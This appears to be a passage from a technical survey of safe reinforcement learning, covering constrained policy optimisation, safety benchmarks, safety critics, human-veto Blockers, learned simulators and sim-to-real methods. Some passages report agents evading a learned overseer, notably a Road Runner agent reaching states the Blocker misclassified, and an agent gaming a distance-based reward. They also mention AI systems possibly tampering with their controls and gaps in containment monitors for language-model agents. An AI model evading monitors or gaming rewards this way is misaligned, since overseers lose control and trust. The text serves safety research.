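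A high starting penalty avoids early violations but can prevent the agent from learning much. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting penalty of 1,000 on simple tasks, and the policies stayed within the safety limit, but some earned far less reward. The protection also ends once the penalty has come down. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run. Its unsafe behavior then increased faster than the penalty could adjust.

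Several methods use control theory to reduce these swings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that sets the Lagrange multiplier with a PID controller, so the multiplier also responds to how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats the earlier update rules as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this instability a broadly recognised challenge, and finds it worse when a network sets a separate multiplier for each state, partly because the network may set the multiplier too high for safe states near a hazard.

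### Small steps within the budget

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, to keep every policy within the budget during training. The algorithm changes the policy in small steps. At each one, it looks for the most rewarding change that should keep the cost within budget:

$$\max_\pi\; E\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{E\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

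The advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy, and $A_R$ is the same quantity for reward. $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's. If the current policy has a discounted cost of 20, the budget is 25 and $\gamma=0.99$, the new policy's actions may add at most 0.05 per step on average.

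The averages run over states that the old policy visits, because the algorithm has no data from the new one yet. The new policy may go elsewhere and incur higher costs there. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any single state. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.1$, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound says nothing. To reduce the term to 1, the designer would have to make $\delta$ almost 20,000 times smaller, and learning would be extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the budget if the first policy is within it, but they set it aside because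 its steps would be too small in practice.

These results assume exact values for the advantages and the current cost, but in practice the algorithm estimates both from a batch of episodes. If a batch has 30 episodes and the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 40, the estimated average cost has a standard error of 7.3. A policy with a true average cost of 30 then appears to meet a budget of 25 about a quarter of the time. CPO shortens any step that breaks the estimated constraint, but this check relies on the same estimates. If the policy is so far over budget that no permitted step satisfies the constraint, the algorithm uses that step only to reduce cost.

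Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots with 9, 32 and 102 state variables. The largest was a simple humanoid that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all tasks, while the primal-dual method often overshot or undershot. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. Without this margin, CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

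CPO is therefore designed to meet the cost budget throughout training, but its practical version does so only approximately. Later variants have similar safeguards. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) is designed to keep every state safe with high probability, but it needs a recovery step and a check after each update because approximation errors can break its constraints. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 method that builds the cost limit into its measure of distance between policies and also switches to reducing cost when a policy is unsafe.

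### Counting violations during training

Before Safety Gym, researchers often compared algorithms by looking for spikes in cost plots or counting violations in their own tasks. With Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues gave them a shared set of tasks and a shared measure, the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot's task is to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, the robot has to avoid marked danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. Combining the three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty gives 18 environments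 with constraints.

Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, and Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A training run that averages 25 per episode has a cost rate of 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run within budget could still include 250,000 unsafe steps. As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a steady run can also have the same cost rate as one that alternates between very safe and very dangerous policies.

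They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that ordinary PPO's result is 1.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
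| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO failed to meet the budget fully on almost every task, while the Lagrangian methods came close. This reversed the 2017 result, although Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out the learned failure prediction. The comparison used three runs per task and hand-tuned settings, so it does not establish each algorithm's best possible performance.

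The Lagrangian methods kept costs low but earned much lower rewards. On Doggo they earned between 0 and 5% of PPO's reward, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk well. Ray and colleagues also identified a limit on how safe such training can become, because standard model-free methods that do not store past experience must keep having unsafe contacts to learn about them.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a direct successor to Safety Gym. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. It has eight kinds of task, including one in which a spider-like robot must keep certain legs off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe learning methods for 500 million steps each, usually with ten runs per task. These included PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, and CRPO, which doesn't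 use a Lagrange multiplier. CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is within budget and reduces cost when it is not.

No method was best on all tasks, and learning a safe policy from 64-by-64-pixel images remained "largely unsolved". Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its final cost is below 25, and they report violations during training separately. Their main ranking therefore measures safety after training, although Safety Gym had also compared methods on safety during training.

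### Correcting one action at a time

A budget allows some unsafe steps, so it doesn't suit a machine that must never exceed a limit. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) aims for safety in every state. It adds a "safety layer" after the policy network to change any action likely to break a constraint.

The constraint concerns a measurable quantity $\bar c$, such as the temperature in a data centre, that must stay at or below a limit $C$. A small network takes the state $s$ and gives a vector $g(s)$, which describes how much each part of the action $a$ changes that quantity in one step:

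$$\bar c(s')\;\approx\;\bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a .$$

The prediction is linear in the action, although $g$ can depend on the state in a complicated way. If the policy proposes an action $\mu$, the layer looks for the nearest permitted one:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c(s)+g(s)^\top a\le C .$$

If $\mu$ already satisfies the constraint, it stays unchanged. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, where the predicted value is exactly $C$. The shortest way there runs at right angles to the boundary, in the direction of $-g$, so the corrected action is $a^*=\mu-\lambda g$ for some positive $\lambda$. Putting this into $\bar c+g^\top a^*=C$ gives

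$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c+g^\top\mu-C}{g^\top g}\right).$$

Suppose the data centre is at 26 degrees and the limit is 27. The action has two parts, extra computing load and extra cooling, with $g=(2,-1)$. The policy proposes $\mu=(0.8,\,0.1)$, which would raise the temperature to $26+1.6-0.1=27.5$. The formula gives $\lambda=0.5/5=0.1$, so the corrected action is $(0.6,\,0.2)$, which has less load and more cooling and a predicted temperature of exactly 27. With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one requires a correction at a time, and apply the correction with the largest $\lambda$.

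The calculation takes almost no time, but it is only as accurate as the prediction. It also checks only the next step, so it could let a car approach a wall until it was too late to brake. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limit some distance before the real boundary. They consider this margin sufficient for physical systems where one or a few corrections can avert danger.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks: keeping a ball close to a moving target in one or three dimensions, and steering a spaceship between walls to reach a target. In ten runs of each task, the layer prevented all violations in the evaluation episodes that followed each training episode. Penalties for coming close to the boundary did not prevent all violations, whatever the width of the penalised zone. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the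 target.

The count of zero violations excludes the episodes used to train the safety layer. Before each task, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions to train the layer's prediction network, ending an episode if the agent broke a constraint. They argue that in a real system the limit would be set conservatively and a backup controller would take over when the agent reached it. They also tried a gentler way of collecting data, repeating one random action throughout each episode. The network then predicted more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse.

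The method thus aims for safety in every state from the start of reinforcement learning, but without a proof that the learned prediction is accurate enough. The tasks were also small, with at most nine numbers describing the state. The method can use larger networks, but these results do not show that one linear prediction would be enough for a walking robot, where the effect of a movement may depend on which foot touches the ground.

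### Networks that predict failure

To look further ahead, an agent can learn a safety critic, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the probability of failure after action $a$ in state $s$. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,E\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The network needs no model of the dynamics, because it learns from recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$. A failure in the data raises the estimate for the preceding state, then for the state before that, and so on.

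The equation is also why a critic needs examples of failure. In data without any, $c$ is always zero, and a network that outputs zero for every state and action satisfies the equation, so an agent that has never crashed would learn that nothing is dangerous. The safety layer can learn from near-failures because a temperature of 26.9 indicates that 27 is close, but a signal that records only crashes gives no such warning.

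Thananjeyan and colleagues provide the failures in advance, either collected by people under controlled conditions or taken from accidents during earlier tasks. The agent has one policy that pursues reward and a recovery policy that is trained to lower the critic's estimate. When the critic's estimate for an action proposed by the first policy exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. It only has to reach a state that the critic rates as safe, whereas the reset policy of Eysenbach and colleagues has to return to the start.

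After an intervention, the task policy would normally learn from the action that the robot carried out. It might then keep proposing the dangerous action, because it would never learn what that proposal leads to. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the task policy's proposed action together with the outcome of the recovery action. The task policy learns that proposing to drive at a wall leads to a detour, and it stops proposing this if the detour earns less reward.

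The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ can make the estimated risk of a distant failure too low. With a factor of 0.95, a failure that is certain to occur in 24 steps has a value of $0.95^{24}\approx 0.29$, so a threshold of 0.3 would not trigger the recovery policy. Without discounting, the critic estimates the actual probability of a future violation, and limiting that probability amounts to the every-state demand with a permitted chance of failure. Recovery RL tries to meet this demand during training, but it protects the agent only if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk.

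In six simulated tasks, including pulling out a block without toppling its neighbours, Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times as good as the next best method's. On a physical surgical robot that avoided obstacles using overhead camera images, the trade-off was three times as good. A better trade-off does not mean that violations stopped.

### Erring on the side of caution

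A critic makes its most dangerous mistakes on actions the agent has not tried. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains its critic to overestimate the risk. An extra term in the training objective raises the estimates for actions the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. If the policy starts to favour unfamiliar actions, the critic rates them as riskier than the data alone would suggest.

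Before each step, the agent samples an action from its policy and uses the critic to estimate the action's risk. If the estimate is above a threshold, it samples again, up to 100 times. If every sampled action exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The method also penalizes predicted risk with a Lagrange multiplier and limits the size of each policy update, as CPO does.

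Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+M-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted chance, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $M$ is the term that CPO's bound adds to the budget, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.001$, $M$ is 1.4, which is larger than any probability can be. An average overestimate of 0.014 would cancel $M$, but the designer can't measure the overestimate without knowing the true risk.

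A second theorem bounds the number of failures when the permitted chance of failure shrinks over time. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the number of failures in $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T}$, up to a constant. For the helicopter grid with $10^{12}$ cells and eight actions, and ignoring the constant, this bound is larger than $T$ for the first 8 trillion steps, so over that period it does not rule out failure at every step. The theorem therefore guarantees little for a large state space, even though the algorithm can run there.

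The experiments included robot arms that pushed blocks and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. Since walking is hard to learn, every method started with a controller that could stand. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Even when the permitted failure probability was zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

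Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent cannot avoid every failure if it starts without data and learns only from a signal that indicates failure. Their method limits the probability of failure per episode. Because a failure ends the episode, this limit is both a cost budget and a form of the every-state demand. The guarantee covers training, but early failures still occur because the theorem does not fully account for a network's errors. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also list the safety layer among methods that are unsafe during training. That description fits the layer's initial phase of random actions, but not the zero violations that Dalal and colleagues reported afterwards.

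### MASE and the emergency stop

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, restore a proof of safety during training while still using deep learning to earn reward. Their method, MASE, predicts the cost $\mu(s,a)$ of each action and adds a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$. At step $h$, the agent may take an action only if

$$\mu(s_h,a)+\Gamma(s_h,a)\le b_h ,$$

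where $b_h$ is the current limit. If no action qualifies, the agent uses an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the start. If the margins of error are correct everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability no action ever exceeds its limit.

The agent also receives a penalty of $c/\Gamma$ for the action that led to the stop, where $c$ is a constant and $\Gamma$ is the smallest margin among the actions then available. If that margin is 0.5, the penalty is $2c$, and if it is 0.05, the penalty is $20c$. The penalty is small when the agent stops only because its predictions are uncertain, and much larger when they classify every action as unsafe with high confidence. As the predictions improve, the algorithm recalculates the penalties in its stored data.

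MASE aims to keep the cost within a limit $b_h$ at every step. If $b_h$ is set to the unspent part of an episode's budget, this also covers a budget for each episode, which is stricter than a budget on the average cost. In two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20, MASE met the budget in every episode of five runs, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian repeatedly exceeded it. MASE's final policy earned less reward than theirs, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to stops that cut exploration short.

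The budget here allows some unsafe contacts. Each contact adds 1 to the cost, so if later costs are not discounted, any action is acceptable until the total reaches 20. After that, the robot must stop unless it is sure that the next action will add no cost. Much of the result may therefore come from ending episodes in time rather than from accurate predictions.

The predictions rely on familiar assumptions. One version of MASE uses a Gaussian process, and its theorem requires a bound on the RKHS norm of the cost function. For Safety Gym's many sensor readings, Wachi and colleagues used a deep Gaussian process, a layered version of the model, which the theorem does not cover. Another version is proven to be safe and to earn near-optimal reward, with a regret bound that does not depend on the number of states. However, the designer must supply $d$ features that describe every state and action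 well enough for a simple model to predict rewards and costs. The bound grows as $d^{3/2}$, so ten times as many features make it about 32 times as large. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that suitable features are often hard to find in complicated environments.

The emergency stop is an even stronger assumption. It must work in every state and always bring the agent back to the start, so the theorem applies only where everything is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent had to plan its own way back, whereas MASE assumes that one exists. A simulator can simply be reset. A factory robot may have a stop button and a person who can put it back in position, but a helicopter in a steep dive has neither. Wachi and colleagues note that human intervention can be expensive and suggest that an agent could learn a reset policy instead, which they leave to future work.

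## Moving the danger elsewhere: human blockers and simulators

MASE's emergency stop assumes that something can always put the agent back at the start. Other methods act before anything goes wrong, either by having a person veto dangerous actions during training or by letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. Most of these methods provide no formal guarantee, so the agent's safety depends on how reliable the overseer is or how accurate the simulator is.

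### A person with a veto

In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, a person watches every step of training. The agent proposes an action, and if the person considers it catastrophic, the environment receives a safe action instead and the agent receives a penalty. The agent has no choice about this, unlike Cohen, Catt and Hutter's Mentee, which decides when to defer to its mentor. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person's decisions, and takes over from the person once it performs well on examples held back from its training.

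The Blocker scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn the task.

Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

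| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The overseers needed no skill at the games, because the agent could avoid each of these catastrophes at the last moment. Many real dangers have to be avoided earlier. Even in Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. If an overseer vetoed only imminent accidents, a car might already be unable to brake in time.

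For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were free to take the catastrophic action. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. An agent that has learned to stay out of the zone rarely receives the penalty, so further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, and it attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. The attempts stopped when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, so an agent that keeps learning needs the Blocker permanently.

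The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it was not trained on, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. An early Blocker for Road Runner failed. The agent in that game can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20 but still left one death in every 10,000 frames.

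A good score on held-out examples can't rule out such failures, because those examples were collected while the person was watching, and the agent's behavior may have changed since. An agent that gains reward from a forbidden action will in effect search for cases the Blocker misclassifies.

### The price of attention

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time $C$ that their scheme requires as

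$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed as training examples for the Blocker, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempt. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 attempts and 166 observations, which gives 4.4 hours.

The time was this short only because a new agent attempts catastrophes constantly. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent this careful, they would have needed about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. Training a Blocker therefore takes longer with a safer agent, because the agent attempts fewer catastrophes for the overseers to label.

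Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, where the catastrophe would be walking off a ledge. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge. They estimate that a human would need at least a year to oversee all those frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the rate in the Pong experiment, it would take two and a half years without a break.

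The formula has no term for the number of state variables, but a more varied environment increases $N_{\text{cat}}$ because the Blocker needs examples of each kind of accident. It also increases $\rho$ if some kinds are hard to reach. One proposed remedy is to have the agent look for catastrophes early in training, while the person is there to block them. Another is to call the person only when the agent reaches somewhere unfamiliar, such as a new room. The program that decides when to call must then never overlook a new danger, so it has to evaluate states that nobody has visited.

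### How much the overseer has to know

The scheme builds on *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which describes vetoes and training in simulation as two uses of the same program. The program sits between the agent and the environment and controls which actions, states and rewards pass between them. It can block an action, or connect the agent to a simulator until a person decides that the agent is ready.

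Abel and colleagues also considered an overseer whose estimate of each action's long-term value is wrong by at most $\beta$. If the overseer blocks every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest one, the best action always remains available, and no permitted action is more than $4\beta$ worse than it. With $\beta=10$, for example, the overseer could estimate the best action at 90 when its true value is 100, and a bad action at 70 when its true value is 60. If 90 is the highest estimate, the bad action is permitted because its estimate is exactly $2\beta$ lower.

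They state this bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single bad action followed by optimal actions. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step can lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times the bound when $\gamma=0.99$. Like a budget on expected cost, a rule based on average value can also allow rare disasters.

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) present SABRE, an algorithm that lets a person give feedback between episodes instead of watching in real time. SABRE selects a state the agent has already visited and an action it could have taken there, and the person labels that action either "safe" or "unsafe". The designer supplies a set of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct, and one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.

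A vacuuming robot near a staircase might have several candidate rules for when it is safe to roll forward 10 centimetres. Under each rule, the move is safe beyond some distance from the edge, but that distance varies between rules. The owner has said that the move is safe at 60 centimetres and unsafe at 20. Any rule with a limit between those distances is still possible, so the robot doesn't make the move from anywhere in between. It can roll from 60 to 50 centimetres, stop, and ask after the episode whether the next move would also have been safe. SABRE steers the agent towards places like this, where the remaining rules give different answers, using only moves that are safe under all of them.

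If the designer's assumptions are true, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action, whereas most of the proofs for Gaussian processes allow a small probability of failure. The bound on the number of questions also grows slowly as the designer permits less loss of reward. Reducing the permitted loss from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples this bound, ignoring minor terms, while the bound on the number of episodes grows at least a hundredfold.

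The number of episodes needed still depends on the number of states. With the learning algorithm that Bennett and colleagues suggest for finite state spaces, the bound grows with the fourth power of the number of states, which is $10^{48}$ for the helicopter grid with $10^{12}$ cells. A second version of the theorem allows observations as rich as camera images if a small number of hidden states generates them, and the bound then grows with the ninth power of the number of hidden states. The test problem had 21 hidden states, four actions and episodes of five steps. In five runs of 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe action, queried only 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, and ended with about as much reward as an agent trained without regard for safety.

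The candidate rules have to be simple. In the experiment they were linear, and a standard optimisation method could check whether any two differed on an action. If the set contained every neural network of a given size, including those with the narrow spikes that Berner and colleagues studied, the answers about visited states might never rule out a spike at the next state. The agent could then not leave the states it had asked about.

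### Accidents in a learned simulator

Saunders and colleagues suggested that an agent could learn about catastrophes from a model of its environment, much as chemists avoid substances nobody has ever been exposed to. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues developed this idea into a method called ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). A neural network first learns from recorded experience to predict what each action does. The algorithm then uses this network as a simulator to generate behaviour that never happened, and a person labels it as good, unsafe or neutral. A second network learns to predict the labels, and the agent uses both networks to plan its actions.

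ReQueST generates sequences of behaviour that are useful for a person to judge. Some have a high predicted reward, to reveal cases where the prediction is too high, and others have a low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger. It also generates sequences on which several copies of the reward network disagree, and sequences unlike anything the person has labelled.

In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered the trap. Agents that could request labels only for places they had reached in training had no information about the trap, and 75% of their attempts failed. However, Reddy and colleagues used a program instead of a person to supply the labels, and they trained the simulator on random actions, which can be unsafe. They argue that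 this drawback is tolerable if the simulator is reused for many tasks.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced both the random actions and the program with people. Their agent moved through a simulated 3D arena, which stood in for the real world, and saw it as 96-by-72-pixel images. It had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

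Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. A network trained on their 15,000 recordings learned to predict the next images from the agent's actions. Contractors then watched short clips generated by the network and drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. This took another 10 person-hours in total. To act, the agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carried out the first half of the best one, and then planned again.

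Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard model-free agent, depending on the size of the arena. All of the falls in the ReQueST agent's training were mistakes by the contractors. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the easiest case, although it received the true reward for apples and a penalty for falling. It eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. With larger penalties, the standard agent did not learn the task.

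Rahtz and colleagues also trained the networks again without the recordings that contained a fall. The resulting agent was about as safe, so the method does not depend on examples of real accidents. It learns about danger from the contractors' judgements of the generated clips, whereas safety critics learn from recorded failures.

In another version of the arena, the reward a standard agent received depended on the distance between two blocks. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and hardly performed the task. The ReQueST agent, which got its reward from the contractors' judgements, was the only one that could do the task.

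The method requires people who can explore safely and cover most of what the agent might encounter. Rahtz and colleagues point out that few people can fly a helicopter, and that learning helicopter aerobatics would require recordings of the manoeuvres. Some dangers also give no warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its grip. People must also be able to recognise danger, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper with their own controls in ways nobody notices.

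Designers could in principle watch the finished agent in the learned simulator before letting it act for real, but this simulator was not good enough. Apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long sequences could degrade into a jumble of colours. Rahtz and colleagues instead chose some of the reward network's settings based on how well the agent did in the arena itself, which they acknowledge would not work for a real machine. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines to compute an episode that represented 15 seconds of movement.

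### From simulator to hardware

When engineers understand the physics, they can write a simulator by hand, train a policy in it and transfer the policy to the machine. The simulator never matches the machine exactly, so engineers usually use domain randomisation: they train the policy in many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction or motor strengths.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that this can fail even when every version is nearly right. Suppose that in every version one action leads to a hazard with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, that the reward lies in the hazard, and that the budget allows a probability of 0.6. The agent chooses the first action, which exceeds the budget if the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. Adding more versions with the same error would not help.

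As and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's cost in the simulator and its cost in reality:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,E\big[D(s,a)\big] .$$

$D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulator's next states and the real ones, and $L_C$ is a Lipschitz constant for the expected future cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_C=1$, an average error of 0.01 per step can add 0.99 to the total cost.

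Nobody can measure $D$ without data from the real machine, so SPiDR predicts the next state with several versions of the simulator and measures how much the predictions vary. It adds this variance, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, to the cost of the action. When a four-legged robot is about to stumble, for example, small differences in friction lead to very different next states, so the policy learns to avoid such situations.

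If the added cost is at least as large as the true error term, any policy that meets the budget in the simulators also meets it on the real machine. A second theorem connects the variance to the true error, but it assumes that the real machine behaves much like the average of the simulators. Its bound also contains terms that grow with the number of possible states and shrink only as the number of simulators rises. With eight simulators and 95% confidence, one of these terms is 2.5 times the largest possible distance between any two states, even if there are only two states. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable $\lambda$ exists but does not give a useful value for it.

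In practice, As and colleagues tune $\lambda$ on real hardware. They start with a large value, which makes the policy cautious, and lower it until the measured cost comes close to the budget. If the first value is large enough, the first run is safe, but every later run tests a less cautious policy.

SPiDR's hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car, with five trials, and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with ten. For the Go1, each step on which a joint entered the outer quarter of its range counted as a cost. SPiDR kept both machines within budget, while ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier method designed to cope with simulator errors, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

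Simpler precautions did not work as well. Training the race car's policy with a budget of zero lowered its real cost, but not by enough. In a separate simulated test, training with a much wider range of throttle settings also failed to keep the car within budget.

Eight simulators were enough for SPiDR to stay within budget on three simulated walking and running tasks, and using 32 lengthened training only slightly. SPiDR also worked on a task where a cart swings up a pole and the policy's only input was images of 64 by 64 pixels. It calculated the extra cost from the simulator's own state variables, so the safety calculation, as in VSRL, took place in a much smaller space than that of the images.

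SPiDR does not need to certify states because all exploration happens in simulation. Since the policy does not learn on the real machine, training cannot reveal errors shared by every version of the simulator.

### Training robots inside generated video

Recent work combines these approaches by training robots inside video generators. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model this way, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The video generator predicts what the camera would see after each group of eight movements. One network estimates from the predicted images whether the arm is completing its task, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance success against collisions.

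The networks still needed examples of collisions, which came from a conventional simulator. For each group of four tasks, they learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. Only 50 demonstrations per task came from the real arm, and none of those contained collisions.

On the benchmark's first level, *SafeDojo* had a collision-free success rate 8.25 percentage points higher than the best competing method. On a second level, with obstacles in places the policy had not trained on, it did about as well as the best method that trains without a world model. It also had the best average results on five tasks with a real robot arm.

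Its constraint is loose, however. The average collision probability over an attempt's 16 riskiest steps must stay below 0.2 on average across attempts. An attempt with a three-step collision that the network predicts with certainty averages $3/16 \approx 0.19$ if the other steps are safe, which is within the limit.

The method also depends on whether the generator can depict accidents that are rare or absent in its training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows examples of a video model correctly generating a failed attempt when given faulty movements, but selected examples cannot show how often such a model misses a collision. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers have paid too little attention to safety in this area, and the limits of the training data remain a central problem for rare and dangerous situations. Other algorithms keep correcting their world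 model while the agent explores the real environment, which exposes the agent to danger again.

### Containing language-model agents

A language-model agent's states consist of text and the outputs of tools such as a web browser or a command line, and there is no known Lipschitz constant for inferring the safety of one state from that of another. Engineers can still limit the damage during reinforcement learning by giving the agent copies of files and services, cutting its network access, and having a person or a program monitor its actions. Saunders and colleagues note that a computer task, unlike a moving car, can run slowly enough for a person to intervene, although learning may then take too long. These containment measures restrict what a harmful action can affect, but they do not guarantee that the agent will avoid such actions. They fail if the isolation has a gap or the monitor misses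 a harmful action, as the Road Runner Blocker did.

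## Learned world models: proofs for one version, experiments on another

An agent has to learn on the real machine to correct errors that all its simulators share. Three recent algorithms allow this with a proof of safety during training: ActSafe (2025), SOOPER (January 2026) and SBSRL (May 2026). Overlapping groups of researchers at ETH Zurich developed these algorithms, which come closest among published methods to guaranteeing safety on large problems. In all three, the agent learns a world model from real experience and uses it to plan. The proofs rely on assumptions that suit Gaussian processes. For larger tasks the researchers use neural networks instead, and the proofs do not apply to those.

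### Staying within budget in every plausible world
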